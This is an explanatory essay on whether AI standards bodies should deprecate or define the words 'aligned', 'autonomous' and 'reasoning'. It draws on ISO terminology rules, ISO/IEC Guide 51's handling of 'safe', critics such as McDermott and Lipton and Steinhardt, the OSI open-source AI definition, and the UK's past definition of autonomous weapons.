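# Should AI safety standards deprecate the words "aligned", "autonomous" and "reasoning"?

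## How a standards body accepts, defines or rejects a word

Standards bodies write agreed technical documents on subjects such as screw threads, helmet testing and the meaning of words in a given trade. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national bodies that works closely with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Some of these documents are vocabularies. A committee that writes one can recommend a word, accept it as a synonym or reject it, and committees are now doing this for artificial intelligence.

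Standards bodies have trouble with some of the AI field's most common words, and must decide whether to reject them, define them or leave them alone. People call an AI system "aligned" when its behaviour matches what its makers, its users or humanity at large want from it. They call it "autonomous" when it acts without a person directing each step. "Reasoning" can mean that a system works through a problem, or only that it writes out intermediate text before it answers. All these words had everyday meanings before engineers adopted them, so readers may infer more about a system than anyone has shown.

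ISO's *Terminology work* (2009), or ISO 704, gives the organization's own committees a precedent for rejecting a word. It offers "fireproof" as an example of a misleading and inaccurate term, and considers "fire-resistant" and "fire-retardant" more precise. A test can show how long a wall holds back a fire, but no wall withstands every fire, and someone who takes "fireproof" literally may plan an escape around a wall that will fail. A critic of "aligned" can make a similar complaint, that the word suggests a finished state while a test shows only how a system behaved on that test. Builders may still say "fireproof" despite ISO's rejection of the word. Before a committee can reject a word, it has to settle what the word names.

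### From things to words

Under ISO's method, a committee works out a concept before choosing a word for it. The committee looks at a group of objects, identifies the properties they share and turns these into characteristics, which together make up the concept. The term is the word or phrase that names the concept in a specialized field, and the definition is a statement that distinguishes it from related concepts. ISO defines these words in a separate vocabulary, ISO 1087.

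The current edition of ISO 704, *Terminology work* (2022), uses three computer mice as an example. They differ in colour and number of buttons, but all three detect movement with light sensors. The definition of "optical mouse" therefore mentions the sensors and leaves out the colour and number of buttons.

A concept's characteristics determine what it covers. For a planet in the solar system, ISO lists an orbit around the Sun, enough mass for a nearly round shape, and a cleared neighbourhood around the orbit. Eight bodies qualify. Pluto meets the first two criteria but shares its neighbourhood with other bodies, so it does not qualify. When astronomers adopted that definition in 2006, Pluto's classification changed even though Pluto itself had not. A committee that defined "autonomous" would likewise include some products and exclude others, and choosing different characteristics would change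 which ones qualified. In the 2009 edition, ISO adds that a change in what a definition covers produces a new concept, even if the word stays the same.

Both editions of ISO 704 advise against debating whether an object really exists, on the ground that such discussions are unproductive. A unicorn can have an entry, for example, and a committee could likewise define "reasoning" without first settling whether any machine reasons. But the definition would still need characteristics that somebody could look for in a given system, so the dispute over whether machines reason would become a dispute over which characteristics to choose.

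ISO gives committees some ways to catch a bad definition. Under its *Terminological entries in standards* (ISO 10241-1, 2011), a definition must be able to replace its term in a sentence and be neither too broad nor too narrow. ISO illustrates both faults with the optomechanical mouse, an older device whose infrared sensors track a ball inside it. A definition that mentions only the ball is too broad because it also covers purely mechanical mice. Requiring the ball to be rubber makes the definition too narrow, since older models had metal balls.

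ISO also rejects circular definitions, which use the word they are meant to explain. "Tree with evergreen foliage" is a circular definition of "evergreen tree", and ISO corrects it to a tree that has green leaves all year. Two entries can also be circular if each relies on the other, as when a "virgin forest" is defined as a forest made of a natural tree stand, and a "natural tree stand" as a stand of trees in a virgin forest. The one exception is that a definition may repeat an adjective from the term if another entry defines that adjective clearly. "Autonomous system: system that operates autonomously" would therefore fail. "Aligned model: model aligned with human values" could pass only if a separate entry explained what being aligned consists of, and that entry would be hard to write.

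### Preferred, admitted and deprecated terms

After a committee defines a concept, it rates each word people use for it as preferred (the term it recommends), admitted (an acceptable synonym) or deprecated (a rejected synonym). ISO 10241-1 prescribes how to record these ratings in a terminological entry, the numbered item that contains everything a standard gives about one concept. ISO follows its own rules in that document, so its entry for "domain" is an example.

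| Part of the entry | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 3.3.1 | Lets other entries and other standards point to the concept |
| Preferred term | domain | The recommended name |
| Admitted term | subject field | An acceptable synonym |
| Definition | field of special knowledge | Marks the concept off from related ones |
| Note to entry | The borders of a domain depend on the purpose at hand | Adds information that the definition does not need |
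| Source | ISO 1087-1:2000, with changes | Shows where the entry came from and what the committee altered |

In print, these parts appear one below another, mostly without labels. If ISO had put its "fireproof" example in this form, "fire-resistant" would be on the first line, "fireproof" would be below it, marked as rejected, and a note could give the reason.

ISO defines a deprecated term as a synonym of a preferred term. To deprecate a word such as "aligned", a committee therefore has to say which concept it has in mind, define that concept, and offer another name for it. A proposal without a replacement is incomplete under ISO's rules, even if the objection to the word is sound.

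Defining a word also takes a position on it. If an entry contains only one term, that term is automatically the preferred one. A committee that wrote an entry for "autonomous" and listed no alternative would therefore be recommending the word, even if its members had doubts about it. ISO also treats the choice of one name for a concept as an implicit deprecation of other names for it. If a standard defined "intermediate tokens" as the text that a language model produces before its final answer, and did not mention "reasoning", it would implicitly deprecate "reasoning" as a name for that text. To take no position, the committee would have to leave the concept out altogether.

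ISO recognises two main grounds for deprecating a term. The first is that the term is redundant. Ideally, each term in a field should name one concept and each concept should have one preferred name, so even a sound synonym may be deprecated. The second is that the term is flawed or inaccurate, as with "fireproof". This can include imprecise terms such as "prebake resistance", which ISO says is not necessarily wrong but rejects because "precure heat tolerance" is more precise.

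A standards body rejects a word for one concept at a time. ISO, for example, rejects "load" as a synonym for "force" but keeps it for the application of a force. A committee could likewise admit "reasoning" for the drawing of conclusions from premises and deprecate it for intermediate tokens. That would be much narrower than a ban, and harder for a casual reader to notice. ISO considers it wise to list the competing terms, mark each as admitted or deprecated, and explain the reasons for any rejection.

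### What counts as a good term

The 2009 edition of ISO 704 also sets out principles for forming and choosing terms. A good term is transparent, so that a reader can guess at least part of its meaning from its parts. "Torque wrench" is more transparent than "monkey wrench". A good term is also consistent with related terms, short, grammatical, and native rather than borrowed. It has useful derivatives, as "herb" gives "herbal" and "herbalist", follows familiar patterns of meaning, and avoids confusion. When a concept has several names, ISO tells the committee to prefer the one that satisfies the most principles, but acknowledges that they do not all apply at once.

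Neutrality is the most important principle for loaded terms, words whose everyday meaning suggests more than anyone has shown about the things they name. Terms should be "as neutral as possible" and avoid distracting connotations, "especially negative ones". ISO's example is "language engineering", which could be misread as engineering a language. "Language technology" has generally replaced it, partly for that reason and partly because the older phrase was hard to translate.

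Two things slightly weaken this passage as an argument against the AI words. First, ISO emphasizes negative connotations, while the usual complaint about "aligned" and "reasoning" is that their connotations are flattering. Flattering connotations can distract just as well, so the principle still applies to them, but less directly. Second, the field had already largely changed from "engineering" to "technology", so the example shows a standards body approving a shift in usage, which is easier than starting one.

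Brevity tends to conflict with neutrality and precision. The obvious replacement for "aligned" is a qualified claim that states its object, its test and its limits, as in "aligned with this specification on these tests". ISO regards undue length as a serious shortcoming because people shorten long terms. Here they would drop the qualification and be left with "aligned". ISO's remedy is to give the full form when the term first occurs and the short form after that, which works in a technical document that people read from the start but does little for a headline or a product page.

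### Why both sides can cite ISO 704

The same document that calls for neutral terms also requires committees to respect well-established usage. They should not change widely used terms, even poorly formed ones, "unless there are compelling reasons". A preferred term must also be one that specialists in the subject accept and use. Someone who wants to keep "autonomous" can cite these rules in response to an objection based on the passage on connotations.

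ISO's call for neutrality and its warning against changing established terms both use "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO's drafting language, so neither overrides the other. Precision is a requirement, marked by "shall". ISO writes that the terminology in an International Standard "shall be precise" and lead to clearer communication. Opponents of "aligned", "autonomous" and "reasoning" therefore have a stronger case if they argue that the words are inaccurate than if they object to their connotations. ISO lists "fireproof" as a rejected term, for example, because it is inaccurate.

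ISO does not define what makes a reason "compelling". The "fireproof" example suggests that a serious risk of misleading people should count, and the risk has to be more than one a committee member can imagine, since almost any technical term will mislead somebody. Much therefore depends on whether readers actually draw false conclusions from "aligned", "autonomous" and "reasoning", and whether other terms would prevent this.

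"Established" is also a matter of degree. Computer scientists have written about automated reasoning for decades, but "reasoning model" became common as a label for commercial products only in 2024. A committee might owe more deference to the older use.

ISO's procedure favours caution. When a committee evaluates its sources, it must not take terminological data that reflect one school of thought, unless that school is widely accepted as the state of the art. This rule applies to every field, but it is especially restrictive where researchers disagree about what a word such as "aligned" should mean. ISO then publishes a draft as an International Standard only if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it. A small group that strongly dislikes a popular word is unlikely to win that much support.

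The wording on neutrality, established usage and the grounds for deprecating a term comes from the 2009 edition of ISO 704. In July 2022 ISO replaced it with the fourth edition, which has a clause titled "Acceptability rating" and, according to its foreword, adapts or replaces some of the older examples. The 2009 wording is therefore evidence of how ISO has reasoned about such words, but a committee today would have to follow the 2022 edition.

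### What a rejection does outside the standard

Standards are voluntary, so a company could still advertise an "aligned" model, and a newspaper could still print the word, after a committee deprecated it. A rating does constrain drafters, because ISO requires them to use the chosen terms consistently within a standard.

A standard gains force when somebody with authority adopts it. A hospital can write it into a purchasing contract, a regulator can tell firms to follow it, and a legislature can refer to it in a statute or give firms an advantage for complying. The European Union's AI Act gives firms such an advantage. European bodies such as CEN-CENELEC write standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk AI system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard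 covers. The maker may still prove compliance in another way.

Definitions are likely to matter more than rejections. If a contract requires every autonomous system to have a stop button, and takes its definition of "autonomous" from a standard, the definition determines which suppliers must fit the button. Deprecating a synonym of "autonomous" wouldn't change what any supplier has to do. A vocabulary committee also can't stop companies from using a word in their advertising. For that, a government needs a law that makes the word a protected term, which only qualifying products may carry.

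### The main vocabulary for AI

The principal international vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022). SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology (JTC 1), wrote it for experts and non-specialists, and as a base for other standards, so its choices of terms and definitions can spread to those standards. Its entries cover AI agents, data, machine learning, neural networks, language processing and computer vision, and other chapters describe the life cycle of an AI system and the roles of the people around it. It has an entry for "autonomy" and uses "reasoning" in its definition of "inference".

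SC 42 has already had to decide whether to keep words borrowed from human life, and it mostly kept them. The introduction lists "intelligence", "understanding", "learning" and "decisions", among others, and explains that the committee does not intend to anthropomorphize AI systems, only to describe the fact that some of them can "rudimentarily simulate such characteristics". A reader who looks up a single entry may never see that disclaimer. The entry for "knowledge", however, includes its own warning, a first note stating that in AI the word implies no cognitive capability, and in particular no act of understanding. Under the 2009 edition of ISO 704, a note in the terms-and-definitions clause is normative, so this warning is an official part of the entry.

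## The case for deprecating the words

A warning note like the one under "knowledge" would not satisfy people who want the words rejected, because they object to the words themselves. In their view, calling a model "aligned" credits it with a property before anyone has shown that the model has it, and everyone who repeats the word repeats that claim. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that scare quotes, caveats and footnotes do not remove the risk of giving a narrow technical meaning to a word with a strong everyday one. Most readers will see the word but not the note.

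### McDermott's wishful mnemonics

The complaint is at least fifty years old. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned fellow AI researchers that their field had always been on the border of crackpottery, and blamed part of the trouble on "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of what it is for. McDermott objected to names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which describe what the programmer hopes the part will do. The computer carries out the same instructions whatever the name, but the name affects people who read the code. A programmer who calls a loop UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

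McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Since the new name means nothing, the programmer can only point to what the program does. If that is convincing, the programmer is justified in using the word "understanding".

This is the core of the case against "aligned", "autonomous" and "reasoning". McDermott's rule allows that a machine may understand something. A committee that applied it to "reasoning" would withhold the word until somebody produced evidence, and would have to decide how much evidence was enough. The argument also doesn't assume that the public is gullible. McDermott was writing for other researchers and admitted to the same mistakes, according to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post by Paine (2009) named after McDermott's paper.

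Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the argument to the names of tests. Researchers had given widely cited language benchmarks names such as the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs outscored the human comparison group, typically crowd workers, one headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell replied that the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of these skills, and that programs could do well on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. The point about names still holds, although language models have become far more capable since 2021. If a committee called a set of a thousand questions an "alignment test", people would call any model that passed "aligned", however it behaved outside the test.

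Engineers can reply that they use such words only as shorthand and know what they mean by them. Mitchell answers that the shorthand can mislead the public and the press, and can shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. One of Mitchell's examples is David Silver, the lead researcher on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, who recalled that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. The example shows how experts talk, but it is weaker evidence of what they believe and no evidence of what their readers conclude.

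### Connotations that nobody has argued for

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes three ways machine learning researchers misuse language. The first is the "suggestive definition", a newly coined technical term whose everyday meaning carries connotations that no one has argued for, such as "curiosity" and "fear" for techniques, or "thought vectors" for parts of a model. The second is overloading a term that already had an exact meaning. "Deconvolution", for example, used to mean reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, and now often refers to a different operation. The third is using "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack several meanings together, such as "interpretability". "Reasoning" fits the first category fairly well. "Aligned" is suggestive too, and it is also a suitcase word because it has several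 meanings.

Lipton and Steinhardt also give a reason to be wary of defining a word instead of deprecating it. A new definition can hide a lack of progress. "Reading comprehension" and "language understanding" once referred to grand challenges for AI, but came to mean making accurate predictions on specific datasets. Similarly, fairness researchers borrowed "disparate impact" from a complex legal doctrine and applied it to simple equations, which misled policymakers about how easily engineers could build ethical aims into a system. If a standard defined "aligned" as passing a particular test, an unsolved problem could likewise appear solved because the word's meaning had changed.

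But Lipton and Steinhardt call their advice a set of strong heuristics, not unbreakable rules, and they accept suitcase words as names for aspirations, such as "artificial intelligence" in the name of a university department. By the same logic, a company could have an alignment team without misleading anyone, since the name only describes what the team is working towards. A standard that required "an aligned model" would cause trouble, though, because an inspector would have to decide whether a given model was aligned.

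### Who presses the argument now

LaCroix and colleagues object to a practice they call "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word in a special technical sense, lets the audience understand it in the ordinary sense, and can retreat to the technical definition when somebody objects. They argue that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, while developers measure it through narrow proxies such as the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers. Their example for "reasoning" is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", the paper that popularised prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

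LaCroix and colleagues hold researchers responsible for misreadings they could have foreseen, whether or not they intended them. They also point out that a term is hard to object to once it is established. People can say that language models hallucinate without being challenged, but anyone who denies it must first explain what hallucination is. However, their evidence consists of papers, company descriptions and headlines, and finding out how many people are misled requires experiments on readers.

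Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to claims of "reasoning" because developers extrapolate them from finite benchmarks. A system may be producing likely next words while the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. Bender considers such claims unsupported without a theory of how the system achieves its scores. This standard is stricter than that of McDermott, who asked only for a convincing case. In a 2026 article in *First Monday*, Bender, Nanna Inie and Peter Zukerman propose moving "from wishful mnemonics to accurate nomenclature", with names based on what a system's parts do.

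People who would keep the word "reasoning" have stronger evidence now than they had in 1976. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes from McDermott's passage on UNDERSTAND and G0034 and applies it to "reasoning", but also reports that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the model reasons "like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, whose research group has urged the field to stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking, accepts the result but disputes the explanation. Under McDermott's rule, the solution should count in the word's favour, since it would impress people just as much if the model were called G0034. But it does not settle whether the intermediate tokens record how the model reached the solution, so it does not refute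 the case against calling those tokens "reasoning".

### How ISO and IEC treated "safe"

Standards bodies have already acted on an argument of this kind. ISO and IEC's Guide 51, for committees that write about safety, discourages using "safety" as an adjective. This advice first appeared in ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) and became firmer in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014).

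| | 1990 edition | 2014 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the advice | A note under the definition of "safety" | A separate clause |
| Words | "Safety" as a descriptive adjective | "Safety" and "safe" as descriptive adjectives |
| Instruction | The adjective "need not be used" | Drafters should avoid the adjectives when they add no useful information |
| View of the word | "Not incorrect", but readers are likely to take it as a guarantee | The public often misunderstands "safe" as protected from all hazards |
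| Replacements | "Protective helmet" for "safety helmet"; "protective impedance device" for "safety impedance" | The same two, and "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering" |
| Definition of the noun "safety" | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm | Freedom from risk which is not tolerable |

The reasoning is close to the case against "aligned". A buyer may take "safety helmet" as a promise that the helmet protects against every blow, which no helmet does. ISO and IEC therefore ask drafters to replace "safety", wherever possible, with a word that indicates the objective, such as "protective" for a helmet. "Slip resistant" for a floor is better still, because a laboratory can measure how slippery a floor is.

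ISO and IEC kept "safety" as a noun, which both editions of Guide 51 define in a way that allows for some remaining risk. A committee could treat the AI words the same way, keeping "alignment" as the name of a goal and dropping "aligned" as a description of a product. It could do this with a drafting rule and no terminological entry, since Guide 51 gives its advice as a drafting rule and does not formally list "safety helmet" as a deprecated term.

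A proposal of this kind can also win a vote. Guides need the same 75% majority as International Standards, and the 2014 edition passed with its firmer wording. That edition is still in force, although ISO/IEC have had it under periodical review since October 2024.

The precedent has limits. The clause contains no study of how people understand "safe", so it shows only what the drafters believed about readers. The rule is also a recommendation, and ISO/IEC depart from it in the same document. They define "inherently safe design" as measures that eliminate hazards "and/or" reduce risks, so an "inherently safe" design can still leave some risk, which is what the drafters feared the public would overlook.

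The rule also fits some of the AI words better than others. "Safety" adds nothing to "helmet", since all helmets are for protection. "Aligned" adds almost as little to the description of a commercial chatbot, because every large developer trains its models to follow instructions and refuse some requests. But a buyer learns from the phrase "reasoning model" that the model produces intermediate text before it answers. An opponent of that phrase can't argue that the adjective is useless, and has to show that it misleads people and that another phrase would convey the same information.

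### What remains when nobody may say "aligned"

*Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a way to find out how much a dispute depends on the meaning of a word. It starts with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means.

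In the test, the two sides first stop using the word, and preferably its undisputed synonyms too. They then look for a sentence without the word that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would lead them to agree on the original sentence. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not merely about words, and if they find none, it probably was.

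Suppose a developer tells a hospital that a model is aligned, and the hospital's reviewer denies it. Asked to avoid the word, the developer says that the company's raters approved of the model's answers in 970 of 1,000 test conversations. The reviewer took "aligned" to mean that the model would put patients' interests first in any situation. Chalmers suggests giving the two meanings separate labels, which here could be "aligned-1" and "aligned-2". We can then ask whether the developer and the reviewer disagree about whether the model is aligned in either sense.

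The developer and the reviewer may disagree only about the word "aligned". If both accept the 970 approvals and admit that nobody knows how the model would behave outside the test, the purchasing file can record those two facts without the word. Or they may disagree about the model's behaviour, with the developer expecting it to do as well on the wards as in the test and the reviewer expecting it to do worse. A supervised trial could help settle that. They might also agree on every prediction but disagree about whether the raters' or the patients' approval should count. Further testing wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Somebody has to choose whose approval counts, and the word "aligned" obscured the need for that choice.

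Chalmers notes that agreement can be merely verbal too. If the developer and the reviewer had both signed a document that called the model aligned, but meant different things by the word, the problem might have surfaced only after a patient came to harm. Merely verbal agreement is probably the greater danger for a standards committee, because its members have to agree on a text.

The test has a known exception. If a language's only moral word were "good", people barred from using it could not state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. "Aligned" is probably not one, since the developer and the reviewer managed without it.

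The example partly supports deprecation. It shows that a standard could state its requirements without "aligned", and it supplies the replacement wording that ISO's rules require. But a word can be useful even if people could do without it. Chalmers suggests that the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet may be verbal, yet astronomers still say "planet". He also holds that verbal disputes matter when a law or contract depends on the word, or when the word carries strong approval or blame, as "torture" does. "Aligned" carries approval and could easily end up in a contract, so a committee would have to either define it or keep it out of the text.

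### Replacements can become loaded too

One objection is that a new word will pick up the connotations of the old one or bring some of its own. LaCroix and colleagues unintentionally provide evidence for this. Their appendix lists "hype-laden" terms beside literal descriptions, as an aid to communication and not as a prescriptive glossary. They describe an agent as a model in a control loop with "memory", another word borrowed from human life. They suggest "alignment constraints or guardrails" for "friendliness" and use "learned representations" in their description of reasoning, although "alignment" and "learning" are both on their list of hype-laden terms.

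Some of the replacements are biased in the opposite direction. For "introspection", LaCroix and colleagues write that a model "does not access" its own internal states and only produces text that resembles a description of them. Researchers are running experiments on whether models can access those states, so the definition assumes the answer, just as UNDERSTAND did. "Multi-step pattern completion", their phrase for reasoning, comes close to doing the same. "Intermediate tokens" is a better replacement because both sides can accept that the tokens exist and come before the answer.

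Plain words can mislead too. By Paine's count, McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a" as a label in programs. Replacing a term can also cause problems, even when the new one is sound. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later writers will confuse their readers whether they adopt it or replace it. This is a good reason to replace such words early, though it may be too late to do so for "autonomous".

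Guide 51 suggests a partial answer. ISO and IEC recommended "protective helmet" as a replacement in 1990 and still recommended it in 2014, so they had seen no need to change it in 24 years. This is weak evidence, since it doesn't show how buyers understand "protective". Tying the wording to a measurement, as with "slip resistant", is a stronger safeguard. In the Quanta Magazine essay, the writer plans to treat "reasoning" like "horsepower", which nobody takes literally. But horsepower is a unit that a mechanic can use to measure an engine's output, and "reasoning" has no agreed unit. The objection is therefore strong against exchanging one flattering adjective for another, but much weaker against replacing the adjective with a report of what somebody tested.

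### A ban in a standard does not reach advertising

Guide 51 advises people who draft standards to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", but shops still sell "safety helmets". Similarly, most of the public will see advertisements for "aligned" models and "autonomous" agents and never read the standard.

Defenders of deprecation reply that technical writing influences public language. LaCroix and colleagues think journalists can reasonably treat a term as standard in the industry if researchers use it in their papers. Lipton and Steinhardt point to a European Parliament report that considered rules for robots that "become or are made self-aware", and think it likely that anthropomorphic language in peer-reviewed papers was partly to blame. If standards avoided "aligned", at least advertisers could not cite them to justify using the word. But Lipton and Steinhardt also attribute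 the spread of flattering words to journalists, who like human-sounding descriptions of algorithms, and to investors, who are sometimes drawn to start-ups whose research has been in the news. A vocabulary committee has no influence over either group. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that rejects "autonomous" for road vehicles, is a more direct test of whether companies follow such advice.

Committees can also respond to advertising by writing requirements that protect customers who believe it. The 1990 edition of Guide 51 defined a product's "intended use" by the supplier's specifications and instructions, including "information for publicity purposes", and committees had to look for hazards in both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. So an advertisement that invited drivers to take their hands off the wheel would have added to the hazards that a standard had to cover. The 2014 definition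 no longer mentions publicity and relies on the information provided with the product or, if there is none, on generally understood patterns of usage. But ISO/IEC still require drafters to consider misuse that results from predictable human behaviour, so a committee can still address misuse by customers who believe an advertisement for an autonomous product.

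## The case for keeping the words and defining them

Customers will come across the word "autonomous" whatever a committee recommends, so people who favour definitions want the committee to define it where something depends on its meaning. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. That rule would stay in force even if every standards body deprecated "autonomous", and officials would still have to decide which weapons it covers. The European Union's AI Act also uses "autonomy" in its definition of an AI system. A standards body that drops the word leaves its meaning to the people who write, enforce or litigate such rules.

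Contracts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a hospital orders an "autonomous" delivery robot, and the robot that arrives calls a porter whenever it reaches a closed door. The supplier thinks it has delivered what it promised, and the hospital disagrees. If the contract doesn't define the word, a court may have to define it. A standard definition would have given both sides a shared meaning to refer to before they signed.

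Researchers also have a reason to keep "alignment", because it is the name of a research field and people search for earlier work under that name. The legal argument is weaker for "aligned" and "reasoning", which seem to appear mostly in research papers and product descriptions so far. But legislators often borrow words from engineers, and if a standards committee waits to define these words, a legislature may define them first.

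If the committee deprecated a familiar word, it would still have to define the replacement. Once it had a sound definition, it could use the familiar word for it.

### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that can serve the same purpose. One of his examples is "fish", a word people once used for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one, because cold-blooded animals with gills have far more in common than animals that merely live in water.

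Explication starts with people clarifying which use of the word they want to replace. Carnap then judged the new concept by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of the cases that matter, though the whale example shows that the match need not be perfect. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use, and fruitful, which for Carnap meant that scientists could use it to state many general laws. It should also be simple, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity only decides between candidates that already satisfy the other three criteria.

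Suppose a committee applied this to "reasoning". The committee clarifies that it means the label on commercial language models, and proposes that a "reasoning model" is one that produces intermediate tokens before its final answer. This definition is simple, and it is exact because anyone who can see the model's whole output can check it. It may also be fruitful, if such models turn out to share other properties, such as doing better on long problems. But it is not similar enough to the everyday meaning, because it would include a model that printed a thousand random words before every answer, and hardly anyone would say that such a model reasons. The committee could add that the tokens must improve the answers, which would bring the definition closer to the everyday word but make it harder to check.

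Lipton and Steinhardt warn that a new definition can make an unsolved problem look solved. In Carnap's terms, such a definition gains exactness but loses too much similarity to the word's earlier meaning. Carnap's criteria don't specify how much loss is too much, and they can conflict, as they did when zoologists gave up some similarity to get a more fruitful concept of fish.

Brun (2015) reserves the term "explication" for re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, so would not apply it to a committee making a word more exact for purely practical reasons. A committee can still use the criteria for explication if it takes "fruitful" to mean that a definition helps people write tests, contracts and safety rules that work.

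### A definition, a scale or a condition on use

A committee that keeps a word can control its use in at least three ways: it can fix the word's definition, set a graded scale for it, and allow it only in qualified claims.

A fixed definition either covers a product or doesn't, which is what lawmakers need when a duty either applies or doesn't. But two nearly identical products can be classified differently, and a supplier may redesign a product just enough to escape the duty.

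A graded scale replaces a single dividing line with several steps. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence published a five-step scale, which UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* reproduces. On the first step, a person operates the system. On the second, the system assists the operator. On the third, it carries out pre-set tasks that the operator starts. On the fourth, it acts under supervision in specified conditions after the operator has selected the action. On the fifth, it makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined. A buyer can learn more from this scale than from a yes or a no, but "independent decisions" is hardly clearer than "autonomous", and anyone attaching a duty to the scale still has to choose the step at which the duty begins.

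Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system both have modes with different levels of autonomy. It would make more sense to rate each mode on an autonomy scale than to give the whole product a single number.

A standard could instead require writers to qualify these words. A manufacturer could then write "autonomous in intercepting rockets, with an operator able to stop it", but not "autonomous" by itself. This is close to deprecation, since it discourages the bare adjective much as Guide 51 does with "safe", but writers can still use the word if they say what it covers. Such a rule suits "aligned" better than a fixed definition does, because nobody has to agree on how much good behaviour is enough. It would not help an official who has to decide which weapons need approval.

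### "Open source AI"

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, released *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* to fix the meaning of a contested term. Companies were calling AI systems "open source" although their licences contained restrictions not allowed in open source software, a practice the OSI calls "openwashing". The OSI also wanted to give regulators a shared definition. According to Gizmodo, it discussed the definition for years with people from more than 35 countries.

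Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which Digital Trends quotes, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. Developers must also describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system. Most companies disclose much less than this, according to The Decoder's *Open Source Initiative releases first formal definition of open-source AI*.

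Meta immediately rejected the definition, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). Gizmodo noted that Meta's Llama models failed to meet it because their licences limited some commercial uses, such as improving other language models, and because Meta had not fully disclosed the training data. Nik Marda of Mozilla, cited by Digital Trends, thought Google's Gemma would not have qualified either. Meta's rejection is poor evidence that the definition was bad, since a company whose product fails has an obvious reason to object. One could also object that the definition is too lax, because the OSI asks for information about the training data but not for the data itself.

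It is unclear whether companies had changed their usage by 2026. Some developers say "open-weight" when they publish a model's trained parameters but not everything used to produce them. But that phrase is older than the OSI's definition, so its spread would not prove that the definition worked.

The OSI did make the claims in the dispute easier to check. Before, the two sides could mean different things by "open" and never find out. Now a reader who doubts that Llama is open source can look for a restriction in its licence. That is useful even if Meta never changes its advertising, though it falls well short of getting companies to comply.

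### The British definition that no weapon could meet

The main warning about definitions comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, which for some years required an autonomous weapon system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Army Technology reported that the ministry distinguished such a system from an automated one, which follows a programmed set of rules. Under these definitions, a weapon that searched a valley for anything shaped like a tank and fired without human approval would have counted as only automated.

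No existing weapon understood intent in this sense. *Lords AI committee*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, criticised the wording for putting autonomous weapons "in the realm of science fiction". A government with such a definition could promise never to build an autonomous weapon without giving up any weapon it had or was likely to want. It could also take part in international talks on autonomous weapons while meaning something quite different by the term from what the other delegations meant.

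In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the UK government's definition of autonomous weapons "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world's and asked the government to change it within eight months. The committee warned of "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", according to Holyrood's *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"*. It thought that using a different definition from the United States and most other NATO members made it harder to create international law on these weapons.

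The government said in a written answer for the Ministry of Defence that UN experts had not yet reached consensus on a definition. That was true, so there was no single foreign text to copy. But the lack of consensus doesn't explain why Britain needed a threshold so much higher than its allies'.

The ministry did become more flexible, but this did not produce a better definition. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs of flexibility in a military concept note from that summer, and credited pressure from campaigners and Parliament. A later Lords committee on AI in weapon systems was surprised to find that the government had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon, the UK Defence Journal reported. The committee believed that a future-proof definition was possible.

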